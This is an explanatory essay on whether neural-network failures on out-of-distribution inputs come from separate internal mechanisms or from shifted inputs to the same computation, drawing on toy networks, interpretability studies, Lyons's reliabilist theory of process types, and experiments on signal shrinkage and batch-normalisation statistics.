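# Whether distribution-shift failures in neural networks come from separate internal mechanisms or from shifted inputs

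## Distribution shift and the two explanations of failure

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the word "cat", through long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs match the right answers for a set of examples. The network then usually does well on new examples of the same kind but often does badly on other kinds. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network had in training and the data it later receives. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in training.

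When a network fails on such an input, two different things may have happened. The computation behind its earlier successes may have run again and handled the new input badly, much as a bathroom scale shows a wrong weight on a thick carpet. Or a different computation, one with little or no part in those successes, may have run instead. An observer who sees only the wrong answer can't tell which happened.

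### What can shift

Write x for an input and y for its right answer. The training data then have two ingredients. One is p(x), the probability of each input: how often night scenes turn up, say. The other is p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, which expresses the relation between a picture and its correct label. (It is a probability and not a plain rule because labels can be noisy, and because the same blurred picture may show a cat on one occasion and a dog on another.)

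In a covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to Shimodaira in 2000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a standard example, a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

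If p(y|x) changes, the result is a concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates it with a classifier that sorts news articles into local and world news. If the classifier is used for a newspaper in another country, the same article about the same town council has a different correct label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not. For example, a disease may become more common while its X-rays look the same as before. Label shift overlaps with concept shift because, by Bayes' rule, a change in how common the answers are will usually change p(y|x) as well.

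Concept shift can change the correct answer for a familiar input without changing what happens inside the network. If the newspaper article was in the training data, a network without random steps performs exactly the same arithmetic on it as before and gives the same output. The question of a separate mechanism therefore arises only when the input itself is new.

The division into p(x) and p(y|x) is harder to apply to new inputs, however. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that p(y|x) can be compared before and after a shift only on inputs common to both datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states that the training data determine p(y|x) only where p(x) is above zero, and that elsewhere any value is consistent with the data. So if training never included a certain kind of input, the training data do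 not determine the right answer for it. Somebody has to supply that answer, usually the developer who had a particular task in mind.

### Mechanisms in the world and mechanisms in the network

The word "mechanism" has different meanings in two literatures on this subject. In the study of causality, a mechanism is part of the world that generates the data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats any real-world distribution as a product of such mechanisms, so a shift always comes from a change in at least one of them. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) uses the example of altitude and temperature. Two regions may have very different distributions of altitude, but the physical process by which altitude affects temperature is almost the same in both.

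This sense is useful for diagnosis. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a drop in a model's performance among the distribution changes that caused it. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with its average effect over all the orders in which contributors could be added. If the method traced most of a drop to a change in p(x), we would learn a good deal about the world but not which computation in the network produced the errors.

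In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, a mechanism is the set of network parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it along these lines in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives a narrow definition of mechanistic research that requires causal methods applied to a network's intermediate steps, which excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that single units often don't match any meaningful role, so the relevant parts need not be the obvious ones.

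The two kinds of mechanism can change independently. In the newspaper case, the world's mechanism for labelling articles changed but the network's did not. A network can also switch to a different internal mechanism while the world's labelling rule stays the same. Whether a failure comes from a separate mechanism or from a shifted input is a question about the mechanisms inside the network.

### Weights, activations and layers

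A network does its arithmetic in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, write a typical layer in two steps:

a = W·h + b

h′ = relu(a)

Here h is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is a grid of multipliers and b is a list of constants. The function relu (for "rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in a layer's output list is a unit, and a unit whose output is zero is called off, or silent.

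The numbers in W and b are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward. The numbers in h and h′ are activations, which the network computes anew from each input.

Most current language models are transformers. Their attention heads move information between positions in a text, for example from a name to a later pronoun, and their blocks of ordinary layers transform the information at each position. All of these components add their outputs to a running total, which researchers including Barez and colleagues call the residual stream. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can switch off one component and see how the output changes, a method called ablation.

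### Why the easy answers fail

A network with fixed weights computes a single function from inputs to outputs, but it can still produce right and wrong outputs through separate mechanisms. A function specifies only which output goes with each input, and the algorithm that computes it can contain branches. Suppose two networks with nothing in common, one for X-rays and one for road signs, are joined by a switch that sends each picture to the appropriate one. The result is a single network with fixed weights, yet the steps that misclassify an X-ray and the steps that correctly classify a stop sign overlap only in the switch.

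The opposite answer is that every output seems to come from a different process, because every input produces its own activations. A more careful version considers only which units are on or off. Cheng and colleagues justify using this pattern by explaining that, once it is fixed, a network of ReLU layers reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) therefore treats inputs with the same pattern as having the same computational path.

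The problem is the number of possible patterns. For a network with p input numbers, L layers and at most n units per layer, Cheng and colleagues cite an upper bound that grows like n to the power p·L. With 100 inputs, ten layers and 100 units per layer, the bound is 10 to the power 2,000. No real dataset could come close to producing that many patterns, but they also note that a trained network may have a nearly unique pattern for each input. Something similar holds for large language models. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) found that, for each input text, a linear system can almost exactly reproduce the model's prediction without any change to the weights.

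By this standard, correct classifications of two ordinary cats would count as different processes, just as much as a success and a failure would. Cheng and colleagues reduce the number of processes by grouping similar patterns into a few regimes. This suits their purpose of approximating a network with simple models. But the analyst picks the number of regimes and so decides which differences to ignore, which is the question in dispute.

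### Two networks with the same scores

A small example shows that there is a real difference for a better standard to capture. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using two cues. Shape, x1, is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for a dog's. Texture, x2, is +1 for a cat's fur and −1 for a dog's. The cues always agree in the training pictures. The network outputs a score, which is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The developer wants it to go by shape, so the right answer is the sign of x1. Texture stands in for the shortcut cues that real networks often pick up.

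Network A computes

score = 0.3·x1 + 0.7·x2

Network B computes

score = x1 − 1.4·u + 1.4·v, where u = relu(x1 − x2 − 1) and v = relu(x2 − x1 − 1)

Only four inputs are possible.

| Shape x1 | Texture x2 | In training? | Right answer | Score of A | u in B | v in B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
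| +1 | −1 | no | +1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The third row is a cat-shaped animal with dog's fur. In A, shape contributes 0.3 and texture −0.7, for a total of −0.4. In B, the unit u receives 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1 and outputs 1, v receives −3 and outputs 0, and the score is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. Both networks classify the animal as a dog, by the same margin.

Switching off u and v in B leaves score = x1, which is right on all four inputs. The training scores are still exactly 1.0 and −1.0 because both units were inactive throughout training, so B's failure came from units that contributed nothing to its correct training scores.

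A has no such mechanism to remove. Deleting its texture term leaves 0.3·x1, which also has the right sign on all four inputs, but the training scores shrink from 1.0 and −1.0 to 0.3 and −0.3. The texture term, which causes the failure, had supplied 70% of each training score. A test that counted only right and wrong answers on the training inputs would miss this change, because A still gets them all right. A therefore uses the same computation when it succeeds in training and when it fails, and only the input differs.

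Someone who studied B's internals only on training pictures would find a network that uses shape and ignores texture, and would wrongly expect it to do well when the two cues disagree. The weights contain evidence of the second mechanism, but the activations on familiar pictures don't reveal it.

The example also shows that on/off patterns are an unreliable guide to whether inputs go through the same process. They happen to give a sensible result for B, where both training inputs share one pattern and the failures have others. But A can be rewritten with relu units, since x1 equals relu(x1) − relu(−x1) and likewise for x2. Each of the four inputs then has its own pattern, so even the two training successes would count as different processes, although the network still computes the same weighted sum for every input.

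This is a covariate shift only because the developer's rule covers inputs that never occurred in training. The training pictures fit "go by texture" just as well, and under that rule neither network would have made a mistake. Chen and Xia measure concept shift between old and new inputs that do not overlap by pairing each new input with nearby training inputs and comparing the right answers within each pair. Each mixed animal is equally far from both training inputs, sharing its shape with one and its texture with the other. If the two mixed animals turn up equally often, the measure (with the smoothing term that makes the pairing unique) gives both pairings equal weight. The right answers are the same in one pairing and opposite in the other, so the measure equals 1, halfway between no change and a complete reversal of labels, even though the developer's rule never changed.

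### How far behaviour can settle the matter

No external test on those four inputs can distinguish A from B, but the match depends on the cues taking only two values. If both networks receive a cat-shaped animal with no clear texture (x2 = 0), A scores 0.3 and B scores 1. So a well-chosen input can sometimes reveal a difference that doesn't appear on ordinary inputs.

Behavior alone cannot always show which mechanism a system uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two systems of noisy on/off units. In one, the units feed back into each other; in the other, signals run one way along a chain. When the answer is read, the two systems have the same output probabilities for every input. The paper proves that establishing a claim about a mechanism takes, on average, at least log(1/α)/D\* trials, where α is the tolerated risk of error and D\* is the information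 each trial gives against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. For experiments on this pair that only set the input and read the answer at that moment, D\* is zero, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The match is guaranteed only at that moment, and a measurement at another time can tell the systems apart. But for any chosen moment, every network with feedback has a one-way network that matches it at that moment.

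Training also produces networks that differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks, each with six hidden units, to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that reliably encoded the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Behaviour can still rule out hypotheses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal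 numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, such as "())(". Many networks followed one of the two rules to varying degrees, but a small group accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule alone cannot explain their earlier successes, because it wrongly accepts half of the familiar strings that a network should reject.

Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a vestigial circuit, a mechanism left over from early training that the network suppresses on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Such a network would be a trained counterpart of network B. The evidence is circumstantial but fits well. The behaviour appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights unless the training data counteract it. Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase before they settled on counting.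 Network B shows how a leftover circuit could survive, because units that are inactive on every training input don't contribute to training errors, so without weight decay they stay unchanged.

The results can also be explained without a suppressed mechanism. The network may always check both that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and that the first bracket is an opening one, and accept only strings that pass both checks. Every properly nested string would then pass, and every familiar string that should be rejected would fail the count check. In the unfamiliar strings the counts always match, so the label would depend on the first bracket. Weight decay could remove a redundant check as easily as a leftover circuit. Testing more strings would not distinguish the two explanations, because both imply the same label for every possible string of brackets.

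## What makes two runs the same process

If runs are sorted by their on/off patterns, hardly any two count as the same process, while sorting them by the network's overall function makes them all the same. A useful standard has to fall somewhere in between, with a reason for where it falls. Philosophers have looked for such a standard since the late 1970s, though for human beliefs rather than networks. Jack Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019) offers an unusually explicit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) describes it as perhaps the most fully developed psychology-based approach.

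### The generality problem

Lyons built the theory to defend reliabilism, a view about what makes a belief justified. According to its best-known version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Ordinary eyesight is such a process, but wishful thinking is not.

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is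 generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a window pane. The generality problem is that reliabilists can't say whether Smith's belief is justified until they have said which type counts.

Choosing the type case by case would not solve the problem. Conee and Feldman compare it to the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, when the theorist decides which type was suitable only after the race. They ask for a general rule that gives plausible results and does not rely on a prior judgement about whether the belief is justified. Similarly, an engineer who attributes a network's wrong answer to a new process only because the answer is wrong has learned nothing about the network.

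### Algorithms

Lyons starts with algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for turning inputs into outputs. Each step is itself a small mapping from inputs to outputs. His example is three ways of multiplying. To find 23 × 14, a person could look up the product in a very large table. A computer could start at zero and add 23 fourteen times. A schoolchild would multiply digit by digit, shift the second line one place to the left, and add 92 to 230. All three get 322, but they use different algorithms. A complete description of an algorithm breaks each step into smaller ones until it reaches operations that the hardware performs directly.

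He defers to cognitive psychology on which algorithms people use, since researchers there already argue about whether two tasks share a process. Many of them hold that readers can say a word aloud either by finding the whole word in a mental dictionary or by converting its letters to sounds by rule. People plausibly recognise faces by a different process from other objects. But he remarks that no psychologist thinks people recognise ukuleles by one process and candles by another, so psychologists already limit how finely they divide processes.

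### Processing parameters

Algorithms alone are too coarse for Lyons's purpose. Vision in poor light may follow the same steps as vision in daylight, yet a belief formed in poor light deserves less trust. Lyons therefore adds processing parameters (he just calls them parameters), general psychological variables that systematically affect processing across a wide range of inputs. His examples include attention, mood, the contrast of the retinal image, the number of distracting objects and the similarity of a stimulus to a stored template for its category. A processing parameter can change from one run to the next, unlike a network's weights.

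The same algorithm can be more reliable on one occasion than on another, even though it gives the same output for the same input. One explanation is that a processing parameter, such as the light level, can change which inputs the algorithm receives. Dim light produces a different range of retinal images, and an algorithm that handles daylight images well may handle dim ones badly.

A processing parameter can also add noise. Drunkenness, for example, may make the results of someone's reasoning less consistent without changing its steps. This requires the algorithm to include some randomness, which Lyons thinks psychologists have always assumed.

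Finally, a processing parameter can influence which algorithm runs. A person with a lot on their mind is more likely to use a quick rule of thumb than slow, deliberate reasoning. Lyons finds this role the least interesting, because using a different algorithm already makes the process different.

The weight a system gives each cue is also a processing parameter. Human vision, for example, judges depth by taking a weighted sum of estimates from several cues.

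Together, these ideas give his rule that two runs belong to the same process type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same values for all processing parameters.

Under the rule, a processing parameter need not affect success. To find 23 × 99, the computer that multiplies by repeated addition needs 99 additions instead of fourteen, but its answer is no less reliable. The size of the number is therefore a processing parameter for repeated addition. Size makes no difference to someone who uses the table, and for the school method the number of digits matters.

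### Mere content

A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog lead to different thoughts. Lyons considers this merely a difference in content, not in process. Some contents, such as faces or words, may trigger specialised algorithms, but showing that they do requires evidence beyond the difference in content.

He has to defend this claim because a function is a set of input–output pairs, and anyone can split that set into cat pairs and dog pairs and say there are two algorithms. If that were enough, any difference in input would count as a difference in process, and the psychologists would have nothing to debate.

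Lyons's defence for algorithms is a condition called unitariness. A function is unitary with respect to a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it and no smaller part of the mechanism can, by itself, compute any part of it. A complete description of an algorithm may mention only unitary functions. In practice, if no lesion (damage to a particular part of the brain) could destroy dog recognition without also destroying cat recognition, the two do not involve distinct algorithms. Lyons considers it a well-educated guess that dog and cat recognition cannot be damaged separately, but that visual and auditory recognition of cats can.

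The terms "general" and "a wide range" are too vague to define processing parameters, so one proposal appeals to psychological laws. A variable is a processing parameter for a given algorithm only if psychological laws describe its effects on processing and at least one of those laws governs that algorithm. There are presumably laws about mood and about the match between a stimulus and a template, but none about seeing cows in Cambridge on a Tuesday. If a one-off burst of radiation disturbs someone's thinking and no psychological law covers the effect, the process type stays the same, because the radiation is a cause but not a parameter.

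These conditions have a surprising result when a birdwatcher uses a single algorithm for all birds but, without knowing it, identifies some species much more reliably than others. In at least some such cases, Lyons counts all her identifications as products of one process and therefore as equally justified. He compares her to someone who "multiplies" by adding. This person gets 2 × 2 right by luck, but the belief that it is 4 is no better founded than the belief that 2 × 3 is 5, because the same process produced both.

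Often, though, a lasting difference in how the birdwatcher identifies two species would reflect some general variable. Suppose the birdwatcher checks seven features to identify a blue jay and only two to identify a crow. The number of features is a processing parameter because, unlike "being a crow", it could apply to any bird. The two identifications therefore come from different processes.

He accepts the same result for logic. Someone might judge an argument by trying, for a fraction of a second, to picture a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, and accept the argument if nothing comes to mind. This procedure takes no account of logical form, so it works the same way whether the argument is valid or contains a classic fallacy. If the processing parameters are also the same, the person wrongly accepts the fallacy and rightly accepts the valid argument through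 the same process.

### Process and environment

Reliability depends on both the process and the environment it runs in, and Lyons deals only with the process. In a familiar philosophical example, a man named Henry looks at a real barn in a region full of fake ones, where beliefs that something is a barn are often false. Henry is using an ordinary process in an unusual environment. The process recognises artefacts in general, including silos, tractors and probably staplers, so the fake barns barely reduce its reliability.

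This separation leaves part of the original problem unsolved, including the question of what range of situations to measure reliability over. In *Cognitive Processes for Epistemologists*, Lyons says that an account of processes goes a substantial way toward solving the generality problem but does not solve it. *Algorithm and Parameters* presents its account as a solution partly because it uses "generality problem" only for the question about processes.

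In these terms, a news classifier that moves to another country's newspaper keeps its process and changes its environment.

Lyons also makes the optional assumption that processes and processing parameters are internal to the thinker. On that assumption, the light in a room is not, strictly speaking, a processing parameter. The relevant variable is how much information about an object reaches the person because of the light. Likewise, darkness on a street could affect a vision network only through the pixel values it receives and the activations they produce.

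### Why success rates cannot define a process

James Beebe proposed a different rule in 2004, which *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) describes. All runs of a type must solve the same kind of problem, use the same algorithm and take place in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. Many types meet these conditions, so Beebe chooses the broadest one that is statistically homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the probability of a true belief. For example, the type includes bright light if vision is more accurate in it, but leaves out the day of the week if accuracy is the same every day.

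The cat-and-dog example shows the problem with Beebe's rule. If network A's four possible inputs are equally common, it is right half the time. If we divide its runs by whether shape and texture agree, its accuracy is 100% in one group and zero in the other. The rule would therefore assign A's successes and failures to different processes, even though A computes the same weighted sum every time.

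Dutant and Olsson prove that the problem is general. Let T be a process type, and let P(true | T) be the probability that a run of type T produces a true belief. Suppose that one such run did produce a true belief. Call the set of all runs of T that did so T+. Then

P(true | T+) = 1

If P(true | T) is less than 1, separating out T+ changes the probability, so T is not homogeneous and the rule cannot select it. Any type the rule selects for a true belief must therefore have a reliability of 1. By the same argument, any type it selects for a false belief must have a reliability of 0. Every true belief would then be justified, even a lucky guess, and no false belief would be, however carefully it was formed.

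They then consider several repairs. Counting only divisions that move the type across some threshold of reliability would not rule out the division into T+ and T−, because T+ is always above the threshold and T−, the set of runs that produced false beliefs, is always below it. Ignoring small changes would not rule it out either, because at least one of the two sets always differs from T in reliability by 50 points or more. If T is right 90% of the time, for example, T+ is 10 points higher and T− is 90 points lower.

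A more promising repair excludes divisions that refer to the outcome. The philosopher Wesley Salmon included this restriction in the account of probability that Beebe drew on. Dutant and Olsson respond with the example of Smith, who carelessly calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. Near maple trees she is often right, so "near maple trees" becomes part of the process type and may make it reliable, although she is no better at telling trees apart there. Network A has the same problem, because we can check whether shape and texture agree without knowing the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kampa's 2018 proposal as a variant of Beebe's solution meant to address Dutant and Olsson's concerns.

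Lyons avoids the collapse because a belief's truth does not influence the processing that leads to it, so truth cannot be a processing parameter. By the same argument, a sharp drop in a network's accuracy on some group of inputs may be a reason to look for a separate mechanism, but it can't make that mechanism separate.

### How clear are lesions and laws?

Checking whether two runs use the same process is easier in a network than in a brain. Psychologists mostly have to guess what a lesion would do, whereas a researcher can switch off any component of a network and run the same input again. The results can still be ambiguous, as they are for network A.

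Whether A's function is unitary depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the exact score, the function is unitary, because the shape term alone gives scores of 0.3 and −0.3, the texture term alone gives 0.7 and −0.7, and none of these matches A's score on any input. But if the output is only the label "cat" or "dog", the function is not unitary with respect to the whole network, because the shape term alone gives A's label for both training pictures, and the texture term alone gives it for all four inputs.

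The lesion test's results also depend on how the network is wired. In the relu version of A, separate units handle the positive and negative values of each cue. Deleting the two negative units would stop the network from recognizing ordinary dogs, while ordinary cats would still score 1.0, so by the lesion test cats and dogs would no longer share an algorithm. One could reasonably reply that the two pairs of units follow the same steps with the signs reversed and are therefore two copies of one algorithm, but this relies on a judgement about how to describe the steps, which lesions can't settle.

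Lesioning a component also can't show whether it was idle or redundant. Some of the bracket-reading networks that Li and colleagues trained may contain a leftover circuit that the network suppresses on familiar strings, or they may run a second check on every string, even though the familiar ones don't need it. Removing either component would leave all the familiar labels unchanged, but only the second check would have been running when the network produced them. In the cat-and-dog example, Lyons infers that two abilities share an algorithm because no lesion can separate them. A lesion that does separate two abilities is weaker evidence that they use different algorithms.

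Lyons appeals to psychological laws but admits that he cannot list them and so cannot guarantee that there won't be too many processing parameters or too few. Laws also may not be central to psychology. Cummins reports in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that the classic model of explanation by laws faces many counterexamples and has few defenders. This is a limited problem for Lyons, because he needs regularities that mark out general variables, and these can exist even if citing them is a poor way to explain anything.

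It is unclear how widely a regularity in neural networks must hold to count as a law. Networks with identical scores can differ internally, as He and colleagues found with their 30 small networks, so a regularity in one may be absent from the next. Since Lyons relates each processing parameter to a particular algorithm, a regularity that held in only one network could still count as a law. It would have to hold across a wide range of that network's inputs, including ones nobody has tried.

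Conee and Feldman object more broadly to any theory that takes its types from science. Recognising a face is a visual process, an organic process and an electrochemical process, and each may be a natural category in some science. Lyons agrees that psychology's categories are no more natural than those of neuroscience or chemistry, but he chooses them because he is interested in the justification of beliefs. Researchers who study networks must similarly choose whether to describe single units, groups of units or larger steps, and they have no established psychology of networks to defer to.

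According to PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, philosophers have not settled which response to the problem, if any, is satisfactory.

### Three verdicts for a network

Lyons writes about human minds and makes no claim about neural networks. To apply his theory to them, we have to substitute activations for psychological states and regularities in a network's processing for psychological laws. A run on a familiar input and a run on an out-of-distribution input may then be the same process, use the same algorithm with different parameter values, or use different algorithms.

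His discussion of misperception gives a human example of each. If a neuroscientist stimulated someone's eyes exactly as a real object would, the person would see something that wasn't there by the same process as in normal vision. A novice prospector's wish to find gold makes a yellow rock look like gold. Desire affects perception systematically, so it is at least a processing parameter, and the prospector's process differs from an unbiased observer's even if the algorithm is the same. Macbeth's dagger comes from his own thoughts and emotions, through an algorithm very different from that of ordinary sight.

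A network runs the same process on a new input only if that input produces ordinary values for every general variable inside the network. Suppose a bird classifier is given an image of a species that was absent from training but perfectly matches the pattern it learned for a familiar species. The classifier gives the wrong name, even though nothing about its processing is unusual.

Lyons counts the degree of match to a stored template as a processing parameter, and many out-of-distribution inputs will match less well. He explicitly wants vision of unfamiliar things to count as a different process from vision of familiar ones, even if the algorithm is the same. If a network compares its inputs with learned patterns, and the strength of the match affects its processing in a general way, then an unfamiliar input may make the run a different process in his sense without any hidden circuit taking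 over.

An input's rarity in training does not by itself make the run a different process. Rarity is a fact about the network's history, and on the view that processing parameters are internal, it matters only if it leaves a trace in the activations. Researchers have to find out whether a given network has a variable that tracks familiarity.

Strength of match also varies continuously, so two runs will almost never have exactly the same value. Taken literally, the rule would again make nearly every run its own process. Lyons anticipates this and suggests dividing continuous variables into ranges fixed in advance. He adds that a process can be reliable even if it runs only once, because reliability also concerns what would happen in other cases. This second point helps reliabilists, but anyone who wants to know whether two runs were alike still needs the ranges. Someone has to decide how wide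 to make them, much as Cheng and colleagues had to choose a number of regimes.

The two cat-and-dog networks illustrate the remaining verdicts. In network A, the size of the score, ignoring its sign, is

|score| = 0.7 + 0.3·x1·x2

where x1·x2 is +1 if shape and texture agree and −1 if they don't. Disagreement shrinks the score from 1.0 to 0.4. Four inputs are too few to show that this is a general variable, but in a larger network that judged hundreds of kinds of animal by the same sum, the regularity would hold for all of them. Agreement between the cues would then be a good candidate for a processing parameter, and the failures would come from the same algorithm under another value of it.

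In network B, the failures depend on units that play no part in the training scores, so they involve a different algorithm.

Lyons's rule would therefore separate success from failure in both networks, but for different reasons. The rule suits someone deciding how far to trust an output, because a processing parameter can affect reliability as much as a change of algorithm can. For someone who wants to remove the cause of the errors, the distinction between A and B is more useful, because only B has a separate component to delete. In A, disagreement between the cues is a relation between two inputs.

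## General variables inside a network that a shift can upset

Like network A, a full-sized network can fail because a general property of its inputs has changed, even though its computation is the same. The best-studied cases involve the size of the signal that reaches the output, the averages that some networks store to rescale their activations, and the balance between competing cues. Most of the main experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed some of their conclusions.

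### The size of the signal

According to a common view, networks behave erratically on strange inputs and often give wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift toward one fixed answer, which is often close to the best guess anyone could make without seeing the input. They call this guess the optimal constant solution and define it as

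f\* = the output f that minimises (1/N)·Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the right answers in training and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For an ordinary classifier, f\* is the frequency of each class in training. If 52% of the training pictures show cats, the best constant guess is a probability of 0.52 for "cat".

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions, and the text of Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on shifted data, such as sketches of the same objects, blurred faces and reviews by other customers. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The classifier's score runs from 0.5, when it can't tell them apart, to 1, when it always can. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the best constant guess, with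 three loss functions and five training runs for each network.

The explanation starts from the formula for a layer, W·h + b, where W·h depends on the input and the bias, b, does not. The researchers tested a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the pictures, W·h shrank in the later layers. They also calculated what the networks would output if the signal at one of the last layers were zero, so that only the biases counted. This output was close to the best constant guess.

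Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs produces a final signal of 8 for a cat and adds a bias of 0.1. It converts the sum, s, into a probability of "cat" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Signal | Bias | Total | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9997 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The signal can shrink even if the activations feeding into it are as large as before. For example, activations of (2, 0) give a unit with weights (4, 0) a signal of 4 × 2 = 8. Activations of (0.2, 1.99) have almost the same length but give a signal of only 0.8, because most of that length lies in a direction where the unit's weight is zero. Kang and colleagues also found that activations from unfamiliar inputs lined up less well with the next layer's weights. In this respect the size of the signal resembles the match to a stored template, which Lyons counts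 as a processing parameter. For a simplified class of deep networks, Kang and colleagues proved that training favours weights that respond strongly to very few directions, so a mismatch in any one layer can make the final signal collapse.

Shrinkage explains a loss of confidence better than it explains wrong answers. If the signal for a dog shrinks from −8 to −0.8, adding the bias of 0.1 gives −0.7, and the label is still "dog". The bias reverses the label only if the signal shrinks to between −0.1 and 0. Small signals can lead to mistakes more easily in a network with hundreds of classes, but a confident wrong answer requires a large signal for the wrong class.

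Kang and colleagues report two cases in which a network's outputs did not drift toward the constant guess. When they made tiny changes to digits, calculated to cause errors, the activations grew and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant guess when the pictures were blurry, but gave higher ages when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The Amazon result also has a weakness. To enlarge the shift, they kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is likely to be less confident about those anyway.

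The constant guess depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action on a CIFAR-10 picture: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant guess favours declining. The network declined more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training does not reward declining, almost never declined.

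### Stored averages

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep activations within a standard range. Each layer works on one channel at a time, a channel being the activations that a single learned feature detector produces at all positions in a picture. For an activation z, it computes

z′ = (z − μ) / √σ²

where μ is the channel's mean and σ² its variance, a measure of spread. The layer then usually multiplies the result by a learned number and adds another. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of pictures. Afterward the network uses stored values that describe the whole training set.

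Those stored values can be wrong for new data. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2. On a clear day, an activation of 7 becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1. In fog, which reduces contrast, the channel's activations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 4 is then one standard deviation above the mean, but the stored values turn it into (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, which a ReLU unit would replace with zero. Using the mean and standard deviation from the foggy data would give (4 − 3)/1 = 1, the same as on a clear day.

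Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how much accuracy such an update restores. They used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, at five strengths to 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They recalculated the means and variances on the corrupted pictures, without using any labels or changing any weights. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Eight pictures at a time were enough to reach 48.6%. With so few pictures the new estimates are unreliable, so the researchers mixed them with the stored ones:

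μ̄ = (N·μ_stored + n·μ_new) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N sets how much weight the stored value gets. With N = 16, a single new picture has a weight of 1/17, but using it still improved the results.

The researchers conclude that the altered means and variances can explain most of the damage, but the accuracy figures suggest a smaller share for ResNet-50. The network classifies about 76% of clean pictures correctly. Corruption lowered its accuracy by about 37 percentage points, and the update restored 11.5 of them, less than a third. The researchers also found that errors were higher where the means and variances had moved further. But the size of that movement still predicted errors after the update, so it must also track damage that the update doesn't repair.

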